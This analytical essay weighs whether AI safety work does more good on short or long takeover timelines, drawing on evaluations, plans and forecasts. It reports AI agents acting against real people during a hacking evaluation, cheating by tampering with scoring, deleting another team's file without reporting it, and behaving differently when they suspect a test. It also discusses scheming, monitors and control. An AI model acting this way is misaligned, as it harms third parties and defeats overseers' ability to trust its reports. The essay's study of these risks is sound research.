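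AISI also had to repair its own defences in 2026. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations and promised three changes. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October staff had tightened internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reassessed how they design evaluations. Two months is quick for a government body, but it might be most of a fast takeoff, and the repair came only after something had gone wrong. Later that October, AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress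 had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

### Why some models cheat far more than others

Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a much broader comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they shouldn't. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

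OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, which shows that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in today's models. Differences between companies don't fully explain the gap, because Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

The tracker can't show that more safety work caused the low rates, as critics of the objection might hope. The models also differ in size, age, training data and many other ways, and Gray Swan didn't vary one of these while holding the rest fixed. A 2026 AISI study comes closer to identifying a cause. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese summary, AISI ran hacking evaluations on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found attempted cheating in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs (67 of 475 at the highest). AISI's researchers concluded that cheating depends largely on the particular training methods, including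 alignment training, and not only on how capable the model is. If so, developers can change how often their models cheat. But this was the researchers' interpretation of results from five models, and the rate didn't fall steadily with newer versions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. AISI also treats the figures as lower bounds, because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

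Low cheating rates on tests may also understate how often models cheat elsewhere, because some models may cheat less when they recognize a test. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Cheating may be relevant to takeover because it may lead to other misbehaviour. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, mentions August research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in worse ways. That makes cheating a sensible target for someone with only a year, and it gives the developers with the worst scores more reason for concern.

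### Which rules could arrive in time?

The objector's case is stronger for legislation, because much of the delay is fixed in advance. As of early December 2026, the United States had no binding federal law on frontier AI. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, half a year after the short timeline ends. More lobbying could speed up the vote, but it would shorten the 18-month delay only if it changed the bill's text.

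Voluntary commitments can take effect much faster. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. That leaves eleven months in which they could make a difference, and someone who can improve the standards has only a few weeks to do it.

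The commitments show that some institutional change is possible within a year, but they are little evidence of how much it will reduce the risk. A company can meet a deadline for hiring an auditor without giving the auditor any power to stop a release, and nobody can force it to keep a voluntary promise.

### Plans for a world with a year or two left

A world could also be beyond help because nobody knows what to do in it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, made a similar complaint in January 2025. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, he imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and follow his plan, but would accept no more than a three-month delay. He wanted to have the best possible plan ready and thought the published ideas were insufficient.

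Hobbhahn assumed no scientific breakthroughs, no major treaties and no change in how people build AI. He set two minimum goals for when AI can replace a top researcher. The company must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) well enough to keep out very capable hackers and to stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. And the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully *scheming*, or secretly working against its developers. If both goals are met, the company can use that AI to do perhaps a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than a year.

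The first layer of his plan consists of things companies could start on immediately:

- keep models reasoning in text that people can read, even if that doubles the cost of ordinary use;
- give a full team the job of building monitors for that reasoning and for the model's actions;
- develop *control*, meaning precautions that would still work if the model were scheming and its reasoning were unreadable;
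- find out much more about when and why models scheme.

Hobbhahn didn't think his suggestions were nearly sufficient, and compared them to asking whether a car could at least have brakes. One reader noted that the plan leaves out governments and relies entirely on technical tools. Almost two years later, AISI's results have made the plan look harder. If readable reasoning fails, the plan falls back on control, and in the sandbox experiment a monitor watching only actions missed more than it used to. But several items on the list are ordinary engineering that a few more people could speed up, which we wouldn't expect if extra work achieved nothing.

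Developers have their own versions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes powerful AI by 2030 as plausible and aims for an "anytime" approach, with measures the company could put in place at short notice. Anthropic's alignment blog describes an approach called Bumpers, in which developers test a model for signs of misalignment, correct what they find and test again. It rests on two hypotheses about short timelines. The first is that the warning signs are fairly likely to disappear after a reasonably small number of rounds, and the second is that a model that no longer shows any is very likely to be aligned. If "fairly likely" means 70% and "very likely" means 90% (neither number is Anthropic's), the approach has a 63% chance of success. Anthropic says it isn't certain of the hypotheses, and the second looks more doubtful now that models so often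 suspect they are being tested, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every round.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* plans for a more favourable case, in which a responsible company is in the lead and its managers are willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of takeover.

All of these plans have to get through a dangerous period with human researchers in charge, and Hobbhahn's then hands much of the remaining work to AI. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* illustrates how much work AI could do by imagining 10,000 copies of a trustworthy researcher running at ten times human speed. They would do 100,000 person-years of work in a year, compared with about 600 for the field's human technical researchers in 2025. At that rate, they would match Dearnaley's middle estimate of all past safety work in five or six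 weeks.

If this is roughly right, human work in the short world matters mostly through its effect on whether the first automated researchers are trustworthy. That is a much smaller job than solving alignment, so comparing the hours available with the hours needed to solve alignment would make the short world look more hopeless than it is. The main question is whether researchers can check the AI's work at the handover. MIRI's Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before alignment was solved. The essay replies that an AI reliable on research tasks lasting about a year could build a slightly better successor, which could then do the same. A reader objected that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where cheating is easy to check, and that nobody knows how to check alignment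 research. The essay concedes that some research may need to happen in sequence, in which case even a huge number of AI copies might need a pause to finish it.

### Are today's models unusually safe?

One argument for optimism applies especially to short timelines. Developers first train current models on enormous amounts of human text, which gives the models a detailed understanding of what people value. Forethought's note contrasts this with training an AI from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft, which would hardly require it to learn about human goals. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, it will very probably come from the current kind of model, whereas by 2045 developers may have moved on to something less humanlike.

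Researchers who know the models well find this partly persuasive. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger says he would probably pick the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those a median human would reach. Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further and quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he thinks that models already understand human values fairly well and that progress has been smooth enough for developers to learn from their mistakes.

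But a model can understand human values without acting on them. A model that cheats may know that its user would object, and the worrying results on cheating and monitoring also come from models trained on human text. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet, and Greenblatt expects a lot to break down once they are.

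If the claim is true, success is more likely whatever anyone does, which can be a reason to leave, as Garriga-Alonso did. The claim is evidence that the shortest-timeline worlds aren't doomed, but it doesn't settle whether people should work on short timelines.

### Would developers use the results?

Good research achieves little if developers ignore it, which is less likely on a short timeline. Many safety researchers work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, and MacAskill and Taylor think this makes the companies more likely to adopt new ways of reducing risk. They expect this influence to shrink later as the field gets more crowded, governments take control of projects or the lead passes to China.

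The events of 2026 support the first part. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release with its safeguards off, METR spent months inside Anthropic, and both Kutasov and Lindsey can try their ideas on Claude directly. But access to Anthropic doesn't help much if another company builds transformative AI first. In Gray Swan's test, OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, while Grok 4.7, from SpaceX's AI division, cheated in 50.9% of runs. According to InternetUA, openly downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among those that cheated most. Access therefore raises the value of work in short-timeline worlds where a cooperative company leads by enough to use what researchers give it.

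### How low do the risk estimates go?

Only one well-known view puts the chance of success low enough to support the objection. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Yudkowsky thinks takeover is more than 98% likely, but the arguments in his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are compatible with any probability from 10% to 90%.

| Whose estimate | Assumption | Chance of the bad outcome | Implied chance of avoiding it |
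|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Someone builds superintelligence | Over 98% (takeover) | Under 2% |
| Greenblatt | Almost no political will to deal with misalignment | 75% (takeover) | 25% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | None stated | 25% (things go "really, really badly") | 75% |
| David Dalrymple, of the UK's research agency ARIA | No further progress on alignment | 5–8% (human extinction) | 92–95% |
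| Greenblatt | Strong political will and heavy investment in safety | 7% (takeover) | 93% |

The estimates measure different outcomes, and none is specifically about AI research automated by the end of 2027. They are also opinions, and can change quickly. Transformer reports that Dalrymple cut his estimate from 40–50% to the figure above in January 2026. Still, most of the estimates are so far from 1.6% that the differences in definition hardly matter. The odds of success in Greenblatt's worst scenario would have to become about 20 times worse to reach that figure.

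Someone unsure whom to believe can't simply adopt the most pessimistic number. Suppose a pessimist gives the short world a 1% chance of success and a later world with ten times the work a 50% chance, while a less gloomy forecaster gives the short world 25%. Suppose also that the two worlds are equally likely, and that in both views difficulty follows a bell curve of the same width on a logarithmic scale. Then the later world is the better target only for someone at least 96% sure that the pessimist is right. A small chance that Yudkowsky is wrong matters a lot, because a little extra work would achieve about twelve times as much in a short world with a 25% chance as in one with a 1% chance.

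The objector's best reply is that these figures include success that would happen without further work. Dalrymple's estimate of 92–95% assumes no further progress on alignment, so almost all of it is success of this kind, and further work could add at most 5 to 8 percentage points.

Greenblatt's two estimates are better evidence of how much effort matters. The risk in his best scenario is about nine-tenths lower than in his worst, and he told Transformer that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". This is the closest anyone has come to publishing an estimate of what the objection disputes, and it clearly weighs against the claim of doom. But it is one person's judgment about an enormous international effort with no deadline. If people could achieve only a twentieth of that improvement by the end of 2027, the risk would fall by 3.4 percentage points, a gain shared among everyone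 who contributed. No one has published an estimate of the actual fraction.

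## At what arrival date do estimates place the greatest effect of effort?

Few people have tried to estimate at which arrival date an extra contribution would do the most good. The most detailed attempt is Forethought's research note of January 2026, in which MacAskill and Taylor compare worlds where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. Their estimate of the value of avoiding a takeover peaks for the 2035 date. This gives the doomed-worlds objection little support, because the reasons for the peak have little to do with whether short-timeline worlds are beyond help.

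### Three arrival dates

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops advanced AI first. The fast, software-driven takeoff raises the risk that one company or government gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that nobody can stop it from doing what it wants.

By 2035, AI at least as good as today's has had about a decade to spread. Governments and companies are used to it, and some of its effects have appeared, perhaps including faster science, better tools for reasoning, more convincing propaganda and easier access to biological weapons. The United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance of overtaking it, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Today's leading companies may have lost their position to rivals or to a government project.

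In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower than in either earlier scenario, so people might have a long time to use human-level AI for safety work. The safety community has had almost twenty more years to learn and accumulate money, although it may struggle to spend that money well if the field is crowded or most of the important work has moved to China.

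### Two ways to improve the future

MacAskill and Taylor measure the future on a scale from 0, for a future after an AI takeover, to 1, for the best future that anyone could achieve. Its expected value is then:

**chance of avoiding takeover × value of the future without takeover**

People can raise either factor. Work against takeover is worth the increase in the first factor multiplied by the second. Work to improve the future, for example by preventing AI-assisted coups, is worth the increase in the second factor multiplied by the first. (Some work does both, but the note mostly treats the two separately.)

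The second factor can be small: MacAskill puts it at 4.4% for the 2027 scenario. If the chance of avoiding takeover in that scenario is 75%, raising it to 76% is worth the same as raising the value of the future from 4.40% to 4.46%. The second improvement may still be hard, but the comparison explains why MacAskill and Taylor care about more than survival.

### What is success worth at each date?

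The estimate of the second factor is the product of the chances of the four steps described earlier that lead to a near-best future. It assumes that nearly all the expected value lies in such futures. Power counts as extremely concentrated if fewer than 20 people control approximately all of the world's resources. Each percentage below assumes no AI takeover and that the steps above it went well.

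| Step | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have influence | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No major failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
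| Value of the future, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's 2035 column illustrates the method. He gives a 75% chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage, and an 80% chance that the United States beats China in the race. He thinks extreme concentration of power is 50% likely under a Chinese lead and 10–20% likely under an American one, depending on the year. With the 10% figure, the risk is 75% × (80% × 10% + 20% × 50%), or 13.5%, which leaves the 86.5% in the first row. Multiplying that by 97% gives 83.9%. The third step reduces it to 16.4% and the fourth to 6.8%.

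The 2035 value is 29% higher than the 2027 value by Taylor's estimate and 54% higher by MacAskill's. So if the two dates are equally likely, work against takeover does more good in the 2027 world only if it reduces the risk there by at least that much more. By MacAskill's estimate, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.5 points in 2027. The required cut depends heavily on the probability of each date. If the short timeline has a 60% probability and the later one 30%, a cut of about 0.75 points in 2027 is enough. With the older probabilities of 20% and 60%, the cut would have to be about 4.5 points.

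Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the printed 0.14, so her premium for 2035 over 2045 should be about 75% instead of 93%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the three dates.

Most of the premium for 2035 over 2027 comes from the two rows that are hardest to estimate, which are guesses about whose values will have influence and how well civilisation will reflect on them. MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of his numbers for reflection and bargaining. If someone thinks any future without takeover, another catastrophe or extreme concentration of power is about equally good, only the first two rows matter, and the premium falls to 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. The note names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that makes the 2027 future less valuable, but the row that measures it directly contributes little to the premium. The note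 could still be right if less extreme concentration also affects the third row.

The fall after 2035 depends heavily on assumptions about China. In Taylor's inputs for 2045, a Chinese lead contributes 25 percentage points to the risk of extreme concentration and an American lead only about 2.5. For 2027, a Chinese lead contributes 5 points and an American lead 19. One reader complained that the note barely explained a major premise, the expected loss of the American lead. The note does say that China may build its own chip industry and that a later takeoff may depend more on expanding industrial production, at which China might be better. This makes a closer race plausible, but it doesn't establish that concentration of power is several times as likely under a Chinese lead. Someone who doubts that claim has less reason to prefer 2035 to 2045.

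Three dates are also too few to locate the peak. Even if the table's values were exact and rose and fell smoothly, the peak could be almost anywhere between 2027 and 2045.

The authors began the exercise expecting later arrival to mean a more valuable future, because short timelines seemed so chaotic, but ended up finding the question much less obvious. They write that a slightly different model, or making the same estimates on another day, could easily have put the 2027 future first. They consider the main lesson to be that people should take the value of success into account at all, which is a good lesson even if every number in the table is wrong.

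### Different dates for different people

Forethought's note says that work against takeover has the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work at the shorter end and funding at the longer end. Counted from January 2026, that range runs from about the start of 2028 to early 2036, which puts the 2027 scenario at its lower edge.

The note doesn't estimate how much risk anyone could remove at each date. It argues that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly achieve enough in a short-timeline world to outweigh the 30–50% premium. Such people are scarce in that world, and there is no time to train many more. By contrast, it would be hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. In a later world, donors can build up organisations gradually and may also be able to pay for thousands of AIs to do research,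 which takes far less recruiting than hiring people.

Money can also grow before it is spent. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community, a movement that seeks the best ways of doing good and supplies much of the field's funding, has grown by 10–25% a year. A fund that grew at those rates from 2027 to 2035 would become between two and six times as large. If total work on the problem grew tenfold and returns were logarithmic, spending the larger fund in 2035 would achieve 21–60% of the reduction in takeover risk that spending the original fund in 2027 would have. A 1.5-fold value premium raises that to 32–89%, so growth alone doesn't make waiting better. Waiting is better if hurried spending in 2027 would lose more than about a tenth of its usefulness under fast growth, or two-thirds under slow growth. Losses of that size are easy to believe for a very large donor with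 thirteen months left.

For work on improving the future, the authors tentatively recommend focusing on timelines of ten years or more, such as AI arriving in 2045. Takeover is less likely on those timelines, so an improvement is more likely to matter. They are unsure whether people could do more or less to improve the future if AI arrived then. People would have better understanding and more resources, but the safety community would probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

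In an August 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gave an example of an idea that took years to find. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their numbers of nuclear-capable bombers, and someone eventually realised that each side could saw its bombers in half where the other side's spy planes would see the pieces. If solutions like this take years of thought, worlds where AGI arrives later will have more of them. But an idea published in 2030 would be available to everyone by 2045, and wouldn't by itself make one more person's work in that later world more valuable.

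The pessimist has a much simpler argument about this second kind of work, and it doesn't require a success curve. If a world has a 25% chance of avoiding takeover and a later one has 75%, the same improvement to the future is worth three times as much in the later world. Krueger's inference therefore follows for this work if it can achieve as much at both dates, although it doesn't follow for work against takeover.

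### Does a more valuable future rescue the objection?

MacAskill and Taylor place the greatest effect of effort at an intermediate arrival date because of the value of what people save. This supports the objection only slightly if the aim is to prevent takeover. They think effort can probably reduce that risk more in a short-timeline world, especially through direct work, which is nearly the opposite of what the objection claims.

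The test used earlier, in which the difficulty of alignment follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, makes it possible to see how much a value premium helps. If the later world gets k times as much work and success there is worth v times as much, the objection can hold only if the short world's chance of success is below Φ(−√(2 ln(k/v))). This uses the spread of difficulty that most favours the objection, and two equally likely worlds. With k = 10:

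| Value of success in the later world, relative to the short one | Limit on the short world's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 (no premium) | 1.6% |
| 1.29 (Taylor) | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 2.6% |
| 1.54 (MacAskill) | 2.7% |
| 4.4 | 10% |
| 8 | 25% |

A premium of about 50% raises the limit from 1.6% to 2.6%. An objector who gives the short world a 10% chance would need success to be worth 4.4 times as much in the later world, far more than either author estimates.

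The premium helps more if the extra people in the later world don't dilute each contribution. On the simple logistic curve, where a year of work moves the log odds equally in both worlds, the limit was about 15% with probabilities of 60% and 30% and an evenly balanced later world. A 1.5-fold premium raises it to 25%, the same as Greenblatt's estimate for a world with almost no political will. So the premium can matter, but mainly to someone who already rejects the argument from neglect.

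One participant in an online discussion placed the greatest effect at intermediate dates because of the chances of success. To them, timelines under five years look "really very hard, though we should still try", while worlds with 5 to 15 years left offer plenty of hope. This view is closer to the doomed-worlds objection than anything in Forethought's table. But it is a judgment about how likely each world is to end well, and the participant still advised trying in the shorter worlds, so they probably don't think work there is pointless.

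### Greenblatt's case for aiming early

Greenblatt argued in March 2026 that most people in the field should focus on short timelines. He gave two reasons besides the neglect and greater danger of worlds where AI arrives soon.

The first is that short timelines are easier to plan for, because less will have changed. In 2026, people know roughly which companies are ahead, how they build their models and who is in government. Ord's description of 2035 shows how much of this could change. He notes that nine years before he was writing, there were no large language models or transformers, the design today's models depend on. Over the next nine years, a financial crash could eliminate the current leading companies, export controls could end up helping China's chip industry, and unemployment from AI could change what voters will accept. Ord concludes that people who take long timelines seriously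 should be more open to approaches that wouldn't work today and less excited about ones tailored to the present. That is sensible, but it also means that more of their effort will go to work that turns out not to help.

Even a small advantage from easier targeting can matter. In Cotton-Barratt's 2015 exercise, the median of five estimates was that present work is 1.5 times as useful for the nearer scenario. If that is still about right, this advantage offsets almost all of MacAskill's premium for 2035, even without counting neglect.

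Greenblatt's other reason is psychological. He thinks short timelines put people in "near mode", where they reason about close and concrete things, which helps them avoid various biases. Hobbhahn's imagined company, which will follow his plan but accept only a three-month delay, illustrates this, because it is much harder to be vague about than an unspecified laboratory in 2045. Nobody has measured how much concreteness improves the work, though, so it seems unwise to give this reason much weight.

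He also thinks that work aimed at short timelines remains fairly useful if AI arrives later. He has the most sympathy for the counterargument that a large share of work should go towards making the future better, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He didn't agree with either claim but was very uncertain. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively support the second claim, but they mostly agree with him about direct work against takeover.

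### Counting decisions instead of arrival dates

*Timelines to what?*, an essay on how to plan around AI timelines, starts from the question of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Some of these decisions come before AI reaches any particular threshold and others after, so an arrival date isn't a deadline. Greenblatt thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by about March 2031. Yet in a conversation reported in the essay, he estimated that roughly 40% of the important decisions will come after 2036.

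The essay then multiplies each period's share of decisions by an estimate of leverage. Work in worlds where the decisions come before 2029 counts three times as much as work in the middle periods, and work in worlds where they come after 2036 counts a third as much. The last column below shows the results if the first multiplier were a third instead of three, as a doomed-worlds objector might think.

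| When the decisions come | Share of decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting | Share if the first multiplier were 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 8% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 39% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 32% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 21% |

Whether the period before 2029 has the largest share or the smallest depends on its multiplier. It ties with 2029–2032 at a multiplier of about 1.7. That is a modest requirement if neglect matters as much as the earlier calculations suggest, but the evidence for a multiplier of 3 is very thin. The figure comes from crudely reusing the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The essay says the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong".

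Whether the shares are weighted can easily change someone's plans. In the essay's example, a person starting a policy career could first spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. On the unweighted shares, the degree is slightly better, because 45% of decisions fall in those years and 1.4 times that is 63%, compared with 60% for starting work immediately. After weighting, the figures are 87% for starting immediately and about 61% for the degree.

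Delaney weighs many of the same considerations without multiplying anything and finds the reasons for shorter timelines a bit stronger. He suggests acting on "30th percentile timelines", the date by which you think AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. On Greenblatt's March forecast, that date is about early 2029. On the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, it is earlier. Delaney calls his answer very simplistic, since in theory people should add up their effect across every date. But as a rule of thumb it is more useful than a fixed year, because it can be updated as forecasts change.

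### Hedging or betting?

Ord thinks governments hedge too little against early AI, while the safety community may be betting on it. Hedging means spending somewhat more effort on short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. Betting means planning as though AI will arrive early.

He worries that government ministers who hear that the date is uncertain will pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts say it might not. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, since by then only the crudest responses will be available. Both points support acting early, whether or not short timelines are the most likely.

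Ord's worry about the safety community concerns its whole portfolio of work. He sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, and thinks the field probably underrates projects that take five years or more to produce benefits. In January 2026, responding to a call for online debate topics titled *Propose a debate topic*, he suggested that effective altruists "aren't giving enough weight to longer AI timelines". He also says that early work has an advantage because AI safety and governance are likely to be more neglected now than later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project will finish too late.

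One reader of Ord's essay doubted that the community hedges well. The reader had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment on a short timeline, and researchers on those problems seemed to assume that they had plenty of time. If this is right, too many people may be working on alignment for short timelines and almost no one on several other problems. That would be a problem for anyone who directs all work on improving the future at a 2045 arrival, because people would still need a plan for preventing a coup if AI arrived in 2027.

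Ord made his recommendations when he estimated about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. The METR findings in November are a good reason to raise that estimate. Someone who now thinks full automation of AI research during 2027 is more likely than not can spend most of their effort on short timelines without betting on them in Ord's sense.

### Have short timelines become crowded?

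Krueger suggests that short timelines may be less neglected than they look. Whether that is true depends on how people divide their effort and how much past work counts.

The crowding may make little difference. Dearnaley's middle estimate is that people have done 10,000 person-years of safety work so far. A field of about 1,100 people will do roughly 1,200 more in the thirteen months to the end of 2027. If all of them aimed at 2027, the total relevant to that world would be 11,200 person-years instead of 10,000. Under logarithmic returns, an extra year of work would then be only about 11% less effective.

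But much of the older work may be useless for the models that companies will have in 2027. In the extreme case, only work done in these thirteen months and aimed at that world counts. Then an extra contribution has a quarter of the effect if four-fifths of the field aim at that world as it would if one-fifth did. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and it will vary by type of work, for example from interpretability to emergency planning.

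Crowding is a limited argument for later dates, because people in a 2035 world will inherit the work aimed at 2027. If all of that work remains useful, the 2035 world has at least as much relevant work as the 2027 world, so crowding can shrink the 2027 world's advantage but can't reverse it. Krueger's argument holds only if much of the work aimed at short timelines becomes worthless when AI doesn't arrive that soon.

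There is no good data on how people divide their effort. Delaney thinks an analysis could be interesting, and *Timelines to what?* offers only the impression that the field may not be far from the weighted shares above. If that impression is correct, people already devote about 44% of their effort to worlds where the key decisions come before 2029. That would be heavy hedging for someone who sees a 15% chance of the decisions coming that early, but it would be the right amount if the multipliers are right.

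Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that safety teams make up at most 1% to 5% of staff at five large AI companies, depending on the company. So even if the safety community is concentrating on short timelines, very few of the people building the technology work on making it safe. The review doesn't show which arrival dates those teams have in mind, so it bears only indirectly on when effort has the greatest effect.

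In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field answered a survey before a meeting about existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and only 22% gave AGI at least even odds by 2030. AGI here meant AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, so their dates for automated AI research would probably be earlier. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more resources for preventing misaligned AI takeover, while those who expected it later tended to want fewer. Overall, respondents leaned slightly towards fewer, and 73% wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

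That pattern fits MacAskill and Taylor's advice quite well, but it shows what people want others to fund, not what they are working on. One critic also pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that widely read memos before the meeting had emphasised the danger of people seizing power. The survey doesn't support the idea that almost everyone in the field is preparing for 2027, but it can't rule out that most of the actual work is aimed at that year.

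### What would a better estimate measure?

The most obvious gap in the estimates is the subject of the objection, the change in takeover risk that work could bring about. Forethought's table gives no numbers for it, though it estimates the value of success to three significant figures in places. Forecasters could estimate the chance of takeover at each arrival date twice, once with the work they expect and once with double that amount. Asking them for the effect of one more researcher would not work, because that effect is too small for anyone to judge.

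Interpreting those answers would still require an estimate of how much work each world will have. Suppose forecasters said that doubling the work would cut takeover risk by 2 percentage points in a 2027 world and by 4 in a 2035 world. If the 2035 world has ten times as much work, doubling it takes ten times as much effort, so under logarithmic returns an extra year of work would still reduce the risk five times as much in 2027. Even if the later future is valued 1.5 times as highly, doubling the work would have to reduce risk nearly seven times as much in 2035 as in 2027 for the later world to be the better target.

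A comment on Delaney's essay proposes a table with specific kinds of work as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rough rating of leverage in each cell. People could then compare the ratings with where effort is going and look for gaps. Ratings of high, medium and low might be enough at first, but the same people should fill in the table again a few weeks later without seeing their first answers. MacAskill and Taylor suspect that their own ranking would change if they repeated it this way, and nobody has yet checked whether anyone else's would.

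## Which kinds of work does the objection count against?

An arrival date that makes one kind of work hopeless can still leave enough time for another. Thirteen months is far too short to finish a new theory of how rational agents make decisions, but it may be long enough to improve a monitoring system or win support for a slowdown. Forethought's note starts from a similar observation, that different strategies make sense on short and long timelines. Anyone who calls 2027 doomed therefore needs to specify which kind of work they mean.

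Delaney roughly sorts kinds of work by the timelines they suit. Policy work inside AI developers can matter on very short timelines, and work on US government policy can matter on nearly all timelines. Policy work in China and middle powers matters more on medium and long timelines, and building a career or growing the field suits those timelines best.

### Research that nobody will finish in time

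The objection counts most clearly against slow technical research. Agent foundations, for example, is the attempt to work out mathematically what it means for something to have goals and act on them, and it may be decades from practical use if humans do all the work. If such a theory is useless until it is complete, a year spent on it makes no difference if AI arrives in 2027. This argument doesn't depend on a success curve or a distribution of difficulty.

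Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, disputes the assumption that an incomplete theory is useless. Even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could be used to prompt the first AIs that do research to work on it. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct an AI to continue it, so partial progress in the last years or months before takeoff could still matter. The argument doesn't depend on long timelines having any significant probability.

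The benefit has to come mostly from influencing the direction of the AIs' research, because work done now would save them very little labour. The 10,000 AI researchers imagined earlier, running at ten times human speed, would do a person-year of work about every five minutes. Someone who spends 2027 on a theory that those AIs would have pursued anyway saves them about five minutes. The year is worth much more if it changes what they work on or helps people check what they produce.

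Several replies to Nesov concern whether anyone would follow the prompt. Jurkovic pointed out that either a company's leaders or the AIs they defer to must decide to pursue the research. He concluded that researchers with long-term projects should work on their credibility now, because a direction the leaders don't respect will probably get no AI labour. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagreed. He argued that no company has much of a lead, and that outsiders could run the research themselves if just one company sold access. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could do it. Another reader, Thane Ruthenis, added that a 90-day lag behind the best models could grow into a gap like the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, 90 days is only about six months of progress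 at the old rate, so Ruthenis's worry applies mainly if progress accelerates much further.

The AI also has to be trustworthy, as a reader called Kajus noted, which narrows the argument. Unfinished human research is most valuable for an AI that honestly does what people ask but is a poor judge of which research is worth doing. An AI with excellent judgement would probably find the right direction unprompted, and a good prompt won't make an AI safe if it is secretly working against its developers. One reader suggested that people should concentrate on handing over a way to verify an approach and some evidence of whether it can work. That seems right, and it would also help with an AI that people trust only partly.

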